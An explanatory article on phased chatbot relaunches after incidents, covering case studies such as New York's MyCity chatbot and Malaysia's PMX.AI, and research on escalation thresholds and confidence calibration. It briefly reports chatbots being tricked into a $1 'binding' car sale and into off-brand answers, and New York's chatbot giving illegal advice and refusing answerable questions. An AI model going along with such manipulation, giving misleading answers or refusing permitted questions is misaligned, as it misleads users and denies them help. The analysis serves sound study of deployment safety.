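# Relaunching a chatbot in phases after an incident: human escalation, threshold tuning and wider access

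## What is a phased relaunch, and when do organisations choose one?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots that companies and public bodies offer today run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text and composes each answer afresh. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Operators, the organisations that run these services, accept some wrong answers. An incident is a failure serious enough to make the operator restrict, change or withdraw the chatbot.

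In a phased relaunch, the operator restores a chatbot to service in planned steps after an incident. It takes each new step only when evidence from the previous one meets conditions written down in advance, known as a gate. If the evidence turns bad, the operator makes a rollback to an earlier version, a stricter setting or a smaller group of users. A relaunch that follows only a timetable isn't phased in this sense, because it can move to the next step even if the chatbot hasn't improved.

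An operator can restrict four things at the start and loosen them later. The most obvious is who may use the chatbot, which can open to staff first, then invited testers, then some share of the public. Another is the range of subjects. A city might let its chatbot answer questions about rubbish collection but not tenancy law. Los Angeles chose narrow chatbots from the outset. Its chief information officer said the city closely curated their content and used no large language models in them (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*).

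The operator can also limit what the chatbot may do or promise. In December 2023 a man got a California Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to accept one dollar for a car worth about $70,000 and to call the deal legally binding. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* includes the episode. The dealership refused the sale and took the chatbot down. It could instead have kept the chatbot for questions about opening hours and models, and left all negotiation to the sales staff.

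The operator can also adjust how readily the chatbot hands over to a person. A system can give each draft answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the answer would be acceptable. The operator sets a threshold, and cases that score below it go to staff. With a threshold of 0.8, a draft that scores 0.75 goes to a person, but if the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, the same draft goes straight to the user.

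### Missed cases, false alarms and who takes over

Escalation means passing a conversation, or a decision about it, from the chatbot to a person. It can go wrong in two ways. A missed case is one that needed a person but was answered by the chatbot, such as a tenant facing eviction who receives a confident but mistaken account of the law. A false alarm is a case that the system escalated or blocked although the chatbot could have answered it safely, such as a resident who waits twenty minutes for a clerk to learn when the library opens. Raising the threshold reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better way of telling the cases apart.

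In a fallback, by contrast, the request goes to another, stricter or less capable AI model, and no person sees it. Fallback is quick and can handle almost any volume, which makes it attractive to operators with millions of users and few staff. But a second model cannot take responsibility for a decision, telephone a landlord or make an exception to a rule, and it may make the same mistakes as the first. Fallback suits requests where the worry is that a capable model might give out something dangerous, though it does little for users who need somebody with authority.

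A hypothetical city runs an advice chatbot for its residents. With full access, the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 100 (1%) need a person. When several landlords ask whether they may reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, the chatbot wrongly tells them that the law allows it, and the city withdraws the chatbot. New York's real chatbot made the same mistake.

Suppose the city now reopens the service to everyone. If the chatbot escalates nothing, it misses 100 cases a day. If it escalates everything, it misses none but raises 9,900 false alarms a day, and staff have to handle every conversation. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a point between these extremes, because a chatbot that escalates nothing is right about escalation in 99% of conversations but fails every resident who needs a person.

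If the city limits access to one resident in twenty, it can expect about 500 conversations a day and about five cases that need a person, provided that the early users ask the same sorts of questions as everyone else. Staff could plausibly read all 500. But five cases a day is very little to learn from, so the city will be slower to gather the evidence that would justify widening access.

### Other responses to failure

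Whatever an operator does after an incident, it is likely to be held responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and denied responsibility because the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence. According to PYMNTS, the tribunal held that the airline could not separate itself from its chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal hears small claims in one Canadian province and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but that reasoning isn't specific to airlines.

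A common and easy response to an incident is to leave the chatbot running and add warnings, as New York City did. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) presented a pilot chatbot for business owners, part of the city's MyCity web portal. Reporters tested it the following spring, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) looks back on what they found. According to the chatbot's answers, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and businesses could take a cut of their employees' tips, both of which are illegal.

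Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. The city made its warnings more prominent and asked users to double-check every answer and not to rely on it as legal or professional advice. THE CITY reported that when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A city commissioner had said "That can't happen to government" about the Air Canada case at a public panel only weeks before.

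Offenhartz reported that Adams told a press conference that letting users find problems was how one developed new technology, and that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". Adams was partly right, because real users find faults that test teams miss. But a small group of users, with staff behind the chatbot, will find many of the same faults, and fewer people will act on bad advice while those faults are being found.

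The NYC Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined the whole portal in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). By then, the city had widened the chatbot's subjects, adding material from its 311 information service in March 2025. The Markup noticed that the city had also apparently limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. This led to false alarms. In the city's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it left 23 unanswered. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot replied that it only knew about city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. A refusal of this kind is worse than an ordinary false alarm because the user gets no answer and isn't passed to a person.

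The city and its auditor also disagreed about how good the chatbot was. The technology office claimed an accuracy above 95%. The NYC Comptroller objected that the office had divided by the wrong total, and that dividing by the number of questions asked gave between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors also reported that 71% of users who left a rating were unhappy, while the office replied that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures probably describe the same complaints. In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. That is 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of 2,200 questions. Someone would have to check a random selection of conversations to measure how often the chatbot was wrong. The ratings don't measure this, because users chose whether to leave one and many could not have spotted an error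 in housing law.

The chatbot never left its test phase. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports, the city had taken it down, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed the removal that July. This history shows the risk of keeping a chatbot running with warnings, which is that the harm continues at full scale and the operator has less reason to finish the repairs while the service is still up.

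Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, changed its assistant Olive without closing it. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reported that callers complained in February 2026 that Olive asked for their date of birth and then rambled about its mother. In Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, a company spokesperson said that several responses about birthdays had been written for Olive. The Sizzle also reported that the company blamed deliberate scripting rather than hallucination, in which a model invents false statements. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that the company removed some of the scripted lines.

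If that account is right, it was reasonable to fix Olive while it kept running, because staff knew which sentences to delete. But outsiders have only the company's word about the cause, and others were less sure that the trouble ended there. Roche (2026), in *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, pointed out that Woolworths had expanded Olive only in January, with Google's Gemini technology. University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treated the episode as a sign of deeper problems with the rollout. An operator who edits a running service may fix the publicised fault and leave others in place.

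A short closure looks like a compromise between repairing a chatbot and withdrawing it. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched PMX.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot that imitates the way he speaks, on 18 July 2026. Its builder presented it as a way to hear voters' concerns, according to CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026). It was offline by the next evening. According to Wong's *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch* (2026), users had got it to write program code and, in one exchange, to answer no when asked about voting for Anwar again. A notice gave its return time as 8 pm on 20 July.

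SAYS's *PMX AI Temporarily Taken Offline* reported that the chatbot was still unavailable after the day it was promised to return, and that it gave an automatic reply about finishing touches. In Business Today's *PMX AI Avatar Undergoing Upgrades, Says Anwar* (2026), from 28 July, the prime minister said that work was continuing and there was no date for its return. It was still offline on 21 September, according to Kamarulzaman and Morden's *Error 404* (2026).

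An operator that knows what went wrong can restore an earlier version or switch off one feature within hours. Finding an unknown cause usually takes longer, and an operator that has announced a deadline may then have to choose between reopening too early and breaking a promise. Wong's own tests found the chatbot's answers on government policy fairly accurate, so the operator might have been able to bring it back without electoral questions or programming. That is a guess, because the notice mentioned only upgrades and improvements.

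MyGOV AI, an older Malaysian government chatbot, went offline in 2025 after giving inaccurate and nonsensical answers and came back about a year later. SoyaCincau (2026) found that it could now look up a user's government records, including traffic fines. If an operator reopens access and adds features at the same time, and errors then rise, the operator will struggle to tell which change to undo.

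Full withdrawal is the surest way to stop the harm. The National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after a consultant, Sharon Maxwell, said it had given her potentially harmful advice, including on restrictive dieting. NEDA's chief executive told VentureBeat that such "off messaging" made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, and blamed a surge of traffic from people trying to trick the chatbot. By the charity's own figures, that is about 25 messages, which is not obviously a small number for a service whose users have eating disorders.

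Withdrawing a chatbot also harms the people who relied on it. When NEDA withdrew Tessa, it was closing its telephone helpline, which had six paid staff and around 200 volunteers, though it denied that Tessa was the replacement. NEDA promised not to relaunch Tessa until it had "everything ironed out". Testing cannot show that every fault has gone, so that promise could not serve as a gate for the relaunch. A usable gate would specify the kind of failure, how many conversations staff must check and how many failures are allowed.

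### When a return in steps makes sense

These cases suggest that a phased relaunch is the better choice only when people would lose something without the chatbot and no single deletion would fix the fault. If people would lose nothing, withdrawal is simpler and safer. By the company's account, Olive's scripted lines could be removed, whereas New York's chatbot gave wrong answers about housing, labour and waste rules, and those answers changed with the wording of the question. Even when an operator cannot list the faults, a phased relaunch can limit how many people encounter them.

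Staffing matters as much, because escalation only works if staff are available to respond. A charity that is closing its helpline would have to keep part of it open to relaunch a chatbot safely. Where one missed case could lead to a death, an operator may reasonably decide that no rate of missed cases is low enough and keep the chatbot off that subject permanently.

Some operators have brought a system back after a suspension, including Anthropic and the maker of the South Korean companion chatbot Iruda. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after US agencies had demanded further fixes.

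It is harder to establish how often operators face this choice. Sinch (2026), a Stockholm company that sells communications infrastructure to businesses, announced in May 2026 that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent for customer communications after deployment. The figure comes from 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries, all responsible for strategy in this area at firms with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel recruited them, and Sinch commissioned and paid for the research, according to its *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026).

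Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) asked respondents whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Of those respondents, 30.7% said yes because of leaked personal or other data, 20.8% because of hallucination or a risk to the brand, 16.8% because nobody could audit what the agent had done, and 5.9% for other governance reasons. These answers don't distinguish a firm that restored last week's version for an afternoon from one that closed its chatbot for good, or show how long ago it happened.

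It is also unclear which group the 74% refers to. The press release refers to enterprises in general, while Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) refers to organisations that had deployed agents, and reports that 62% of the firms surveyed had agents live. If the 74% applies only to that 62%, it amounts to about 46% of all the firms surveyed. Technical leaders were also more likely than business leaders to report a rollback or shutdown (77% against 69%).

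Among firms that called their safeguards fully mature, the share was 81%. Sinch plausibly suggests that better monitoring finds more failures. It is equally possible that firms build up their safeguards after a failure, and asking whether something ever happened does not show which came first. The cover of the North American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* gives customers a third explanation, that the problem is their communications infrastructure. Sinch has an interest in this explanation because it sells communications infrastructure.

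*Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026), an article Sinch produced for the distributor Stacker, goes further and describes the chatbots as "taken offline and restarted". The survey question covers only taking them offline. Sinch did not measure how many of these firms put their chatbot back into service, or how many did so in steps.

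## How can a chatbot tell that a case should go to a person?

Suppose a resident of the hypothetical city writes to the reopened chatbot: "My landlord wants me out by Friday because I pay with a housing voucher. Can he do that?" This case needs a person because the deadline is close and someone may have to call the landlord. The operator can look for signs that a case needs a person before the language model drafts an answer, and again in the draft itself.

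### Signals before the draft

The easiest signal to check is the subject of the message. A fixed rule can send any message that matches a listed subject, such as eviction, to staff, whatever the model would have answered. This takes almost no computing, but somebody has to keep the list up to date. Because the rule only checks for a match, it misses a tenant who writes that "he's changing the locks on Friday", and it raises a false alarm when a student asks how many evictions the city recorded last year.

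Rules can also cover the reason for stopping. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents who work together, lists reasons including too little evidence, a conflict between policies and a decision beyond the agent's authority. No trial supports the design. Recording the reason is still useful, because repeated "too little evidence" cases about one subject probably mean the chatbot's material has a gap.

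A separate classifier, a second model that sorts messages by meaning, can recognise the case of the tenant with the changed locks. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small checking programs, uses two prompts for this. With the first, a model reads the whole conversation and judges whether it warranted a person. With the second, it reads only the last reply and judges whether that reply connected the user to a person. Merely giving a phone number doesn't count.

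An operator could run the first of those prompts on each message before the chatbot replies. This requires an extra model call per message, and a set of conversations labelled by staff to measure how many cases the classifier misses. It will tend to miss cases that its definition leaves out. For example, classifiers that look for dangerous requests, like those in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, would not be designed to flag a message from a tenant in trouble.

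Users can also ask for a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that counts requests for clarification and for a person, resets the counts when the subject changes, and applies a fixed policy to the totals, so a single keyword doesn't trigger a handover. That seems sensible for vague dissatisfaction, but a resident who plainly asks for a person should get one on the first request.

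A chatbot can easily detect signs of frustration, such as a question repeated in capital letters. These signs show how the user feels about the service, so a chatbot that relies on them will miss users who believe a wrong answer. For example, a landlord who is wrongly told that he may refuse housing vouchers has no reason to be annoyed.

### Checking the draft

Once the chatbot has drafted an answer, a checker can compare it with approved sources, such as the city's own housing pages, to see whether they support it. This requires a search, a second reading and staff who keep the pages correct. It is probably the best defence against the voucher mistake, provided the right page exists and the search finds it.

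Finding the right page is difficult. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the top search result was the right entry in the company's list of common questions about 57% of the time. When a language model read the candidates and the relevant rules before choosing, that rose only to about 81%.

An operator cannot assume that a model will hesitate when the evidence is missing. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The experimenters kept each question but replaced its passage with one that no longer supported any answer. A system using semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, still answered most of these questions. A stricter rule that drew on several variants of a model answered only 3.6–7.6% of them. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy,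 because the experimenters could not set its threshold low enough to match the stricter rule. On a second set of questions, however, the stricter rule answered almost nothing even with the correct passage.

The signal that needs least preparation is the model's own uncertainty, which an operator can measure in three ways:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model for a number along with its answer. This costs a few extra words.
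- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. The average is a free by-product, but many commercial services don't reveal it.
- **Agreement.** The system asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one.

These measures aren't interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be reliable while its stated confidence is poor, or the reverse. All of them also assess only the answer, not the user's situation. The model might be 97% sure, and correct, that the landlord is breaking the law, but the tenant would still need help from a person by Friday.

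### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who derived the best rules for trading errors against rejected cases in 1970, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to image recognition, with a method that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to set the threshold, and an operator can't assume they will when it admits new users.

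Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. In the hypothetical city, every missed case counts as an error. At full coverage, the chatbot answers all 10,000 conversations and misses 100 cases, a risk of 1%. If staff take the 2,000 conversations with the lowest confidence, and these include 80 of the 100 cases, the chatbot misses 20 cases in 8,000 conversations, a risk of 0.25%. If staff instead take 5,000 conversations and catch 95 cases, the risk falls to 5 in 5,000, or 0.1%.

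The curve therefore falls as coverage shrinks, but each further reduction in risk requires more reading by staff than the last. Staff caught 80 cases in the first 2,000 conversations and only 15 in the next 3,000. If the confidence scores were random, the first 2,000 would contain about 20 of the 100 cases, and reading them would leave the risk at 1%.

The choice of score affects how steeply the curve falls. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for Qwen-7B, a small model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% when average token probability decided which questions to answer, and 27.1% when the model first judged its own answer. With errors limited to 10%, the model could have answered fewer than 1% of the questions using the first score and about 46% using the second.

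On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5% at 80% coverage, meaning the model answered 80% of the questions. Adding up the token probabilities instead of averaging them gave a lower error rate, 37.5%. A curve of error rate against coverage for one kind of question is therefore a weak guide to another, and an operator needs to draw its own from real conversations.

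Selective prediction is based only on how likely the chatbot is to be right, while learning to defer also takes into account how likely the person is to be right. If the chatbot has a 70% chance of answering a recycling question correctly and the clerk on duty has a 60% chance, the chatbot should keep the question. If the chatbot has a 90% chance on a tenancy question and a housing officer has a 99% chance, the case may be worth passing on, even though the chatbot is more likely to be right than it was on the recycling question.

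The original paper on learning to defer is Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their model learned where particular decision-makers were strong or weak, and at each rate of deferral it was more accurate than a model that only rejected the cases it was unsure about. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained the predictor together with a second component that decides when to defer, using only samples of the expert's decisions. A city that has just withdrawn its chatbot after an incident may have few samples of how its clerks answer the same questions, and a tired clerk may be less accurate than those samples suggest.

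### What calibration means

A confidence threshold of 0.9 is of little use unless the chatbot's confidence scores match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.9 are right. If only 60 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3, and an operator that expected ten errors gets forty.

Researchers average such gaps across all levels of confidence to get the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. They also use the Brier score, which squares the difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and averages the results. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the calibrated set of 100 answers averages 0.09 and the set with 60 right answers averages 0.33.

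Besides being calibrated, a chatbot's confidence scores must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones if a threshold is to pick out the cases that should go to a person. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has zero calibration error, but any threshold would send either every case to staff or none. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 when scores are random.

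### Experiments on confidence

The most direct recent test of stated confidence is *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues. They asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability with every answer. Some questions were mathematical or spatial, and others asked for a particular word from a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

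Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and got 76.0% and 82.7% of the questions right, respectively. Someone who guessed at random and gave 25% as their confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it got 55.3% of the questions right. It was one of Google's newer models, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade improves calibration.

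*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It cites tests in which stated confidence failed a validity check for all seven leading models tested, and reports that uncertainty computed from token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. A model can do fairly well on *ConfidenceBench* by recognising that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable and that a calculation is easy, but a city's chatbot has to tell good answers from bad ones among questions that look alike.

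Token probabilities aren't always better calibrated than stated confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports GPT-4o's calibration error on three sets of claims. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error was 0.37 for both methods. On HoVER, where checking a claim may require several documents, it was 0.40 for stated confidence and 0.41 for token probabilities. With errors that large, an operator who sets a threshold of 0.9 can infer very little about how many answers will be wrong.

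Training can narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training cut the calibration error of a score based on repeated answers from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions similar to the training set. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is about what it had been on familiar questions before training. Models also differ in how they misjudge their own accuracy, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in *Act or Escalate?* (2026). Operators should therefore measure calibration again whenever they change the model or add a subject.

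Agreement between repeated answers is the most intuitive signal, because people who are guessing tend to change their answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested it with 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. For each question, a student collected 50 answers from the model.

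Higher agreement among a model's answers was weakly associated with more correct answers, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). On the science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. The medium-sized model, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

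Those error rates won't carry over to questions about rubbish collection, since the benchmark is hard by design. The students also wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. But Ding reran part of the test on 48 questions, this time recording the versions, and again found that the largest model gave more consistent answers than the medium one but was no more accurate.

Ding also compared agreement among repeated answers with the model's stated confidence and with the probability it gave to its own answer being true. On 50 science questions, the rank correlations were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, differences too small to show which measure is best with so few questions. Agreement was more useful for saving money, because a system that stopped as soon as its answers converged could use 60% fewer attempts with no more errors.

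Ding found that sending low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36% correct answers, while using the medium model for everything gave 40%. The larger model wasn't better at these questions. An operator should check that a fallback does better on the questions it would receive before relying on it, just as learning to defer would take into account how well the clerk handles them.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can change what its confidence score means. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. In that model, a high token probability for the answer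 pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off and to an error with reasoning on.

Reasoning can still be a good choice, since it cut the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. But if an operator turns reasoning on to fix a chatbot after an incident, the old threshold may then let through the wrong cases.

### Long conversations

Almost all of this research uses single questions. *ConfidenceBench* acknowledges that it didn't test conversations of several turns, but residents often tell their story in pieces. The tenant might first ask how much notice a landlord must give, then mention the voucher, and only in the sixth message say that the locks will change on Friday. Each message, read on its own, would not necessarily look alarming.

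Small risks also add up over a conversation. If each answer has a 2% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, a conversation of ten answers has about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A threshold of 0.9 would pass each of those answers. Real errors aren't independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and later ones may build on a mistake. It is therefore important to judge the whole conversation, as in the first *SCOPE* prompt, and to carry counts over from one turn to the next.

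The timing of the handover can also matter. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports tests in which a cheaper model passed a task to a more expensive one early, midway or late in a conversation where the instructions arrived bit by bit. On coding tasks the scores were 96, 94 and 94, and the late handover cost less than half as much as the early one. On database tasks the score hardly changed with timing, and the expensive model working alone did slightly worse than the cheap one. Waiting can be riskier when a chatbot serves tenants than in these tests, because a tenant may act on a wrong answer before a clerk sees the conversation.

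Sometimes a full handover isn't necessary. CHAP also describes an agent that asks a member of staff one narrow question mid-task, such as which of two orders a customer wants to cancel, and then carries on. If nobody replies in time, the agent uses a default. In an eviction case, the only safe default would be to hand the whole case to a person.

### Why the best threshold can move

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when to hand over. A small model writes an answer, and after each token the system updates its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a stronger model takes over. The paper covers handovers between models within a single answer, so it applies only by analogy to handing a conversation to a person.

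The update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the estimated probability that an answer is good starts at 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is twice as common in good answers as in bad ones, the odds double to 3 to 1 and the estimate rises to 0.75. A signal half as common in good answers would instead halve the odds and lower the estimate to 0.43. The system learns from past answers how much each signal should change the estimate, since a raw uncertainty score isn't the probability that an answer is right.

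A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. It gives the threshold

*threshold at step t = q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L*

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, *κ* the cost of each further token and *T* the length of the answer. Shaikh's simulation used 40 tokens and values of 0.9, 0.15, 1 and 0.002. The threshold then starts at about 0.83 and sinks to 0.75. As the estimate starts at only 0.60, the rule gave up on 62% of the answers after a single token.

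The simple rule doesn't account for the benefit of waiting for another token, which brings new evidence at a very small penalty here. The best policy kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole answer, then raised it to 0.75 at the last token, when no more evidence could arrive. It handed over 40% of the answers and got 96.0% right, while the simple rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. When Shaikh made the penalty for each token ten times as large, the best policy was to hand over at once.

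The finding that the threshold should move comes from simulated data and a proof that assumes successive signals are independent. Shaikh has since tried the approach on real models, but with a constant threshold, using a small and a larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone, and the pair solved 74.7% with 37% of the tasks handed over. Any fallback can also fail, as the larger model did on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed.

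If the analogy holds, a chatbot can ask a clarifying question about a parking permit before deciding whether to escalate, because waiting does little harm. It should hand the tenant with a Friday deadline to a person early, because each extra turn takes time the tenant can't spare.

### Confident wrong answers

An uncertainty threshold doesn't help when the model is sure of a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy was good at detecting errors that varied between attempts, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

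Such errors can also lead a manager who watches only the number of escalations to think the chatbot has improved. In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, but the share of cases handed to a person also fell, from 47% to 37%.

A second model from a different family can catch some of these errors. When Tan and colleagues added signals from another model that had been given the answer, detection of repeated errors improved for all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, with a detector trained on the trivia set, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The detectors use the models' internal states, which commercial services usually hide. But an operator could run an open model as the second model, and in one of their tests a detector built on the second model alone did better than the one built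 on the original model.

It is less clear how often two models make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 science questions that both got wrong, about twice what chance would give.

The two figures measure different things, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that the second model got right. Four-option questions also leave fewer ways to be wrong. The safest reading is that disagreement between two models is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

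Signals that don't depend on the model's confidence can still catch a confident error. A rule about eviction sends the tenant to a housing officer however confident the model is. A check against the city's voucher page can show that the draft answer is wrong, if the page is right. If a landlord asks politely about vouchers and believes a wrong answer, neither his wording nor his mood will reveal the mistake. If the rules and the source check also miss it, the city's remaining chance is an audit, in which staff read a random sample of conversations that the chatbot handled alone. The audit may reveal the mistake, but only after the landlord has received the answer.

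## How strict should escalation be, and how is it adjusted?

The right threshold depends on what a review costs and what a wrong answer costs. Call the chatbot's confidence in a draft *p*, the cost of having a person handle the case *r*, and the cost of a wrong answer *w*. If the chatbot answers alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If a person who never errs takes over, the cost is *r*. The operator should therefore escalate when

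*(1 − p)w > r*, which is the same as *p < 1 − r/w*

The threshold is 1 − *r*/*w*. An answer counts as wrong here if it leaves someone without the help they needed, even if every sentence in it is true.

In the hypothetical city, a review costs $6, or about ten minutes of a clerk's time, and a wrong answer costs $120 on average. The confidence threshold is therefore 1 − 6/120, or 0.95. Sending a draft with a confidence of 0.93 has an expected cost of $8.40, so it is cheaper to pay a clerk $6 to review it. At a confidence of 0.97, the expected cost is $3.60, so the draft can go to the resident without review.

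After the voucher incident, the city raises its estimate of *w* to $600, which moves the threshold to 0.99. The incident probably showed that the old estimate was too low, since it didn't make each wrong answer more harmful to tenants. The estimate should include residents' losses as well as the city's, because an operator that counts only its own losses will escalate too little.

Clerks also make mistakes. If they do so with probability *h*, the expected cost of escalating is *r* + *hw*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/*w* − *h*. With *h* at 0.03 and *w* back at $120, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. The draft with a confidence of 0.93 now stays with the chatbot, because handing it to a clerk costs $6 plus $3.60 in expected mistakes. Shaikh arrives at the same threshold for the last token of an answer, with a stronger model in place of the clerk.

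This threshold can never rise above 1 − *h*, which is 0.97 here, however expensive a wrong answer becomes. An operator close to that limit would gain more from training its clerks than from escalating more cases. The formula also uses the same *h* for every case, although clerks probably make more mistakes on difficult ones.

The rule for a perfect reviewer is a version of Chow's, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it depends only on whether the true probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a steady bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the city's chatbot overstates its confidence by 0.04, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.91.

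The simple rule requires estimates of *r* and *w*. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They multiplied review time by reviewers' hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an undetected error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so the simple rule gives a threshold of 0.36. But when they tested a range of thresholds on held-out data, the cheapest was consistently near 0.5.

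Their cost formula may explain part of the gap. It adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the same cost for each error caught, so every error counts twice. With perfectly calibrated scores, the formula would put the threshold at 0.68. An operator would do well to treat the calculated threshold as a starting point and test nearby values on real conversations.

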